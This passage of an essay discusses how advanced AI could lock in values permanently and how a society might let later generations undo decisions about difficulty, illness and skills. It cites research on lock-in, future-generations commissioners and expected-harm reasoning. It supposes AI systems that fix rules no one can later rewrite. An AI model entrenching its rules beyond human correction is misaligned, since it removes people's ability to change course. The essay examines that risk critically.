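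Laws usually weaken over time, even when they were meant to last, because officials die, successors reinterpret the laws and rivals overthrow the government. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove most of these causes of change. An institution could store a detailed record of its founders' values in many places and compare the copies to correct errors. It could also run on AI systems that hold those values, and check each new system against its predecessors. If it had no serious rivals, they think it could pursue the same goals for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They argue only that this would be technically feasible, not that anyone will do it.

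William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, describes other routes. Rulers who do not age could keep power indefinitely. People could alter their own minds so that their opinions never changed, or design their successors' preferences. A generation that designed its children always to love effort, or never to want it, would not need a law about difficulty.

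Forethought's *Is eutopia the default outcome post-AGI?* treats the value of the future as the product of many factors, including how well people understand wellbeing. A serious early mistake on one factor could therefore lose most of that value. Suppose there are ten factors and a society scores 0.9 on each. Its future is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent of the best possible. If it scores 0.1 on difficulty and 0.9 on the rest, the figure falls to about 4 per cent.

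The scale behind such figures is controversial. Forethought concedes that most people would rather have a pleasant, free and peaceful world for certain than a 10 per cent chance of the best possible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction, but argues that they are mistaken. Someone who agrees with most people will worry less about missing the best future, but can still object to fixing a level of difficulty before anyone has tried living with it.

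Some rules may be worth making permanent. Yudkowsky guesses that humanity's extrapolated volition would adopt a bill of rights against "deadly darknesses" and might keep it in force even if people later changed their minds. But he thinks he would get at least three wrong if he wrote ten such rights himself. The risk of error might be worth taking for a permanent ban on torture, but hardly for a permanent rule about musical implants.

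### Which mistakes people could undo

For some skills, keeping difficulty is the safer mistake, because people can always remove it later, while a lost skill can be hard to recover. The viola da gamba, a bowed instrument that the cello gradually displaced, had almost vanished by the nineteenth century. Arnold Dolmetsch and others revived it from the 1890s, using surviving instruments, music and old instruction books. They succeeded, but they had living string players to learn from and could not be sure that they sounded like the original players. An AI with perfect recordings would be a better guide than an old book, but it would be much less useful if nobody wanted to learn.

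When the difficulty is illness, keeping it is a much worse mistake than removing it. About 60 million people die each year. If an AI could prevent half of these deaths, each month of delay would lead to 2.5 million preventable deaths, and a later generation could not bring those people back.

| | If the AI removes too much difficulty | If the AI leaves too much difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Fatal disease** | People can stop using a bad treatment | The dead cannot come back |
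| **Skills** | People can relearn them if teachers and the wish to learn survive | People can accept help at once, but cannot recover the years |
| **Orchestras and schools** | Rebuilding takes years and enough people at the same time | Members can close them quickly |
| **Open problems** | Nobody can make a solved problem unsolved | Someone can solve them later, though some people needed the answer sooner |
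| **The wish to make an effort** | There may be nobody left who wants it back | People can still change it later |

The difference affects how sure a decision-maker should be. Suppose that wrongly withholding implants does a town 1 unit of harm a year, and that the town would notice and allow them after twenty years, for a total of 20. Wrongly allowing them also does 1 unit of harm a year, but rebuilding a world in which people practise takes sixty years, for a total of 60. The town should then allow implants only if it is more than 75 per cent sure that doing so is right, because at 75 per cent the expected harms are equal (0.75 × 20 = 0.25 × 60).

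This argument for caution works only if the town reviews the ban. If it never does, the harm from wrongly withholding implants has no limit, and caution is no longer the less harmful choice.

### Ways to let later people decide

If a rule has an expiry date, later people don't have to organise its repeal. But the decider must stop enforcing a rule it may still think right, and somebody has to settle what happens next. If a ban on implants lapses and many people quickly get them, the result may be very hard to undo, so a ban of that kind should probably stay in force until a vote replaces it. A refusal to supply a medical treatment should instead lapse unless somebody can justify it again.

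Repeated votes keep the old rule in place while people consider a new one, which avoids the gap in government that Madison feared. Fourteen American states ask their voters every ten to twenty years whether to call a convention on the state constitution. In 2017 New York's voters said no by more than four to one. Such a vote gives people born later a regular chance to object, but the decider has to obey the result. In a town where the founders never die, newcomers would also need more than their share of the votes, or each generation would need to set its own level where that is possible.

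A guardian can speak for people who don't have a vote yet, but only while the people whose decisions it delays tolerate it. A 2015 law gave Wales a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies and reviews how well they consider the long term. Those bodies must take reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations or explain publicly why they have not, but the commissioner has no veto. Israel's parliament created a similar office in 2001, with the right to ask for time to examine bills. It appointed nobody to replace the first commissioner, whose term ended in 2006, and later abolished the post.

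If unborn people had a guardian, an AI that sets the level of difficulty would have to disclose its reasons to the guardian and wait for a reply. But the guardian could not ask unborn people what they wanted either, and might mistake personal preferences for their needs. A guardian who loved climbing, for example, might conclude that future generations needed dangerous mountains. The guardian's role would therefore be better suited to objecting to irreversible steps than to proposing a level.

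A decider's most demanding task is to preserve the means to choose otherwise. An AI that favoured Ease would have to help maintain teachers, workshops and people used to managing with little help, even if it thought nobody should want them. An AI that favoured Effort would have to keep developing the help it withheld, so that people could have it promptly if they changed their minds. In *Yoder*, Burger recalled that medieval religious orders preserved important parts of Western civilisation by withdrawing from the world. Communities that keep life difficult might preserve practice and craft in the same way.

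But the children in those communities would then be working hard partly for the benefit of strangers who might one day want their skills. They would need to know what life was like elsewhere and have a real chance to leave, and children elsewhere would need enough practice at difficult things to be able to join. Someone would also have to be able to change the rules. A town's cellos, teachers and desire to practise would be little help if the AI that made the rules had vanished and nobody else could rewrite them.
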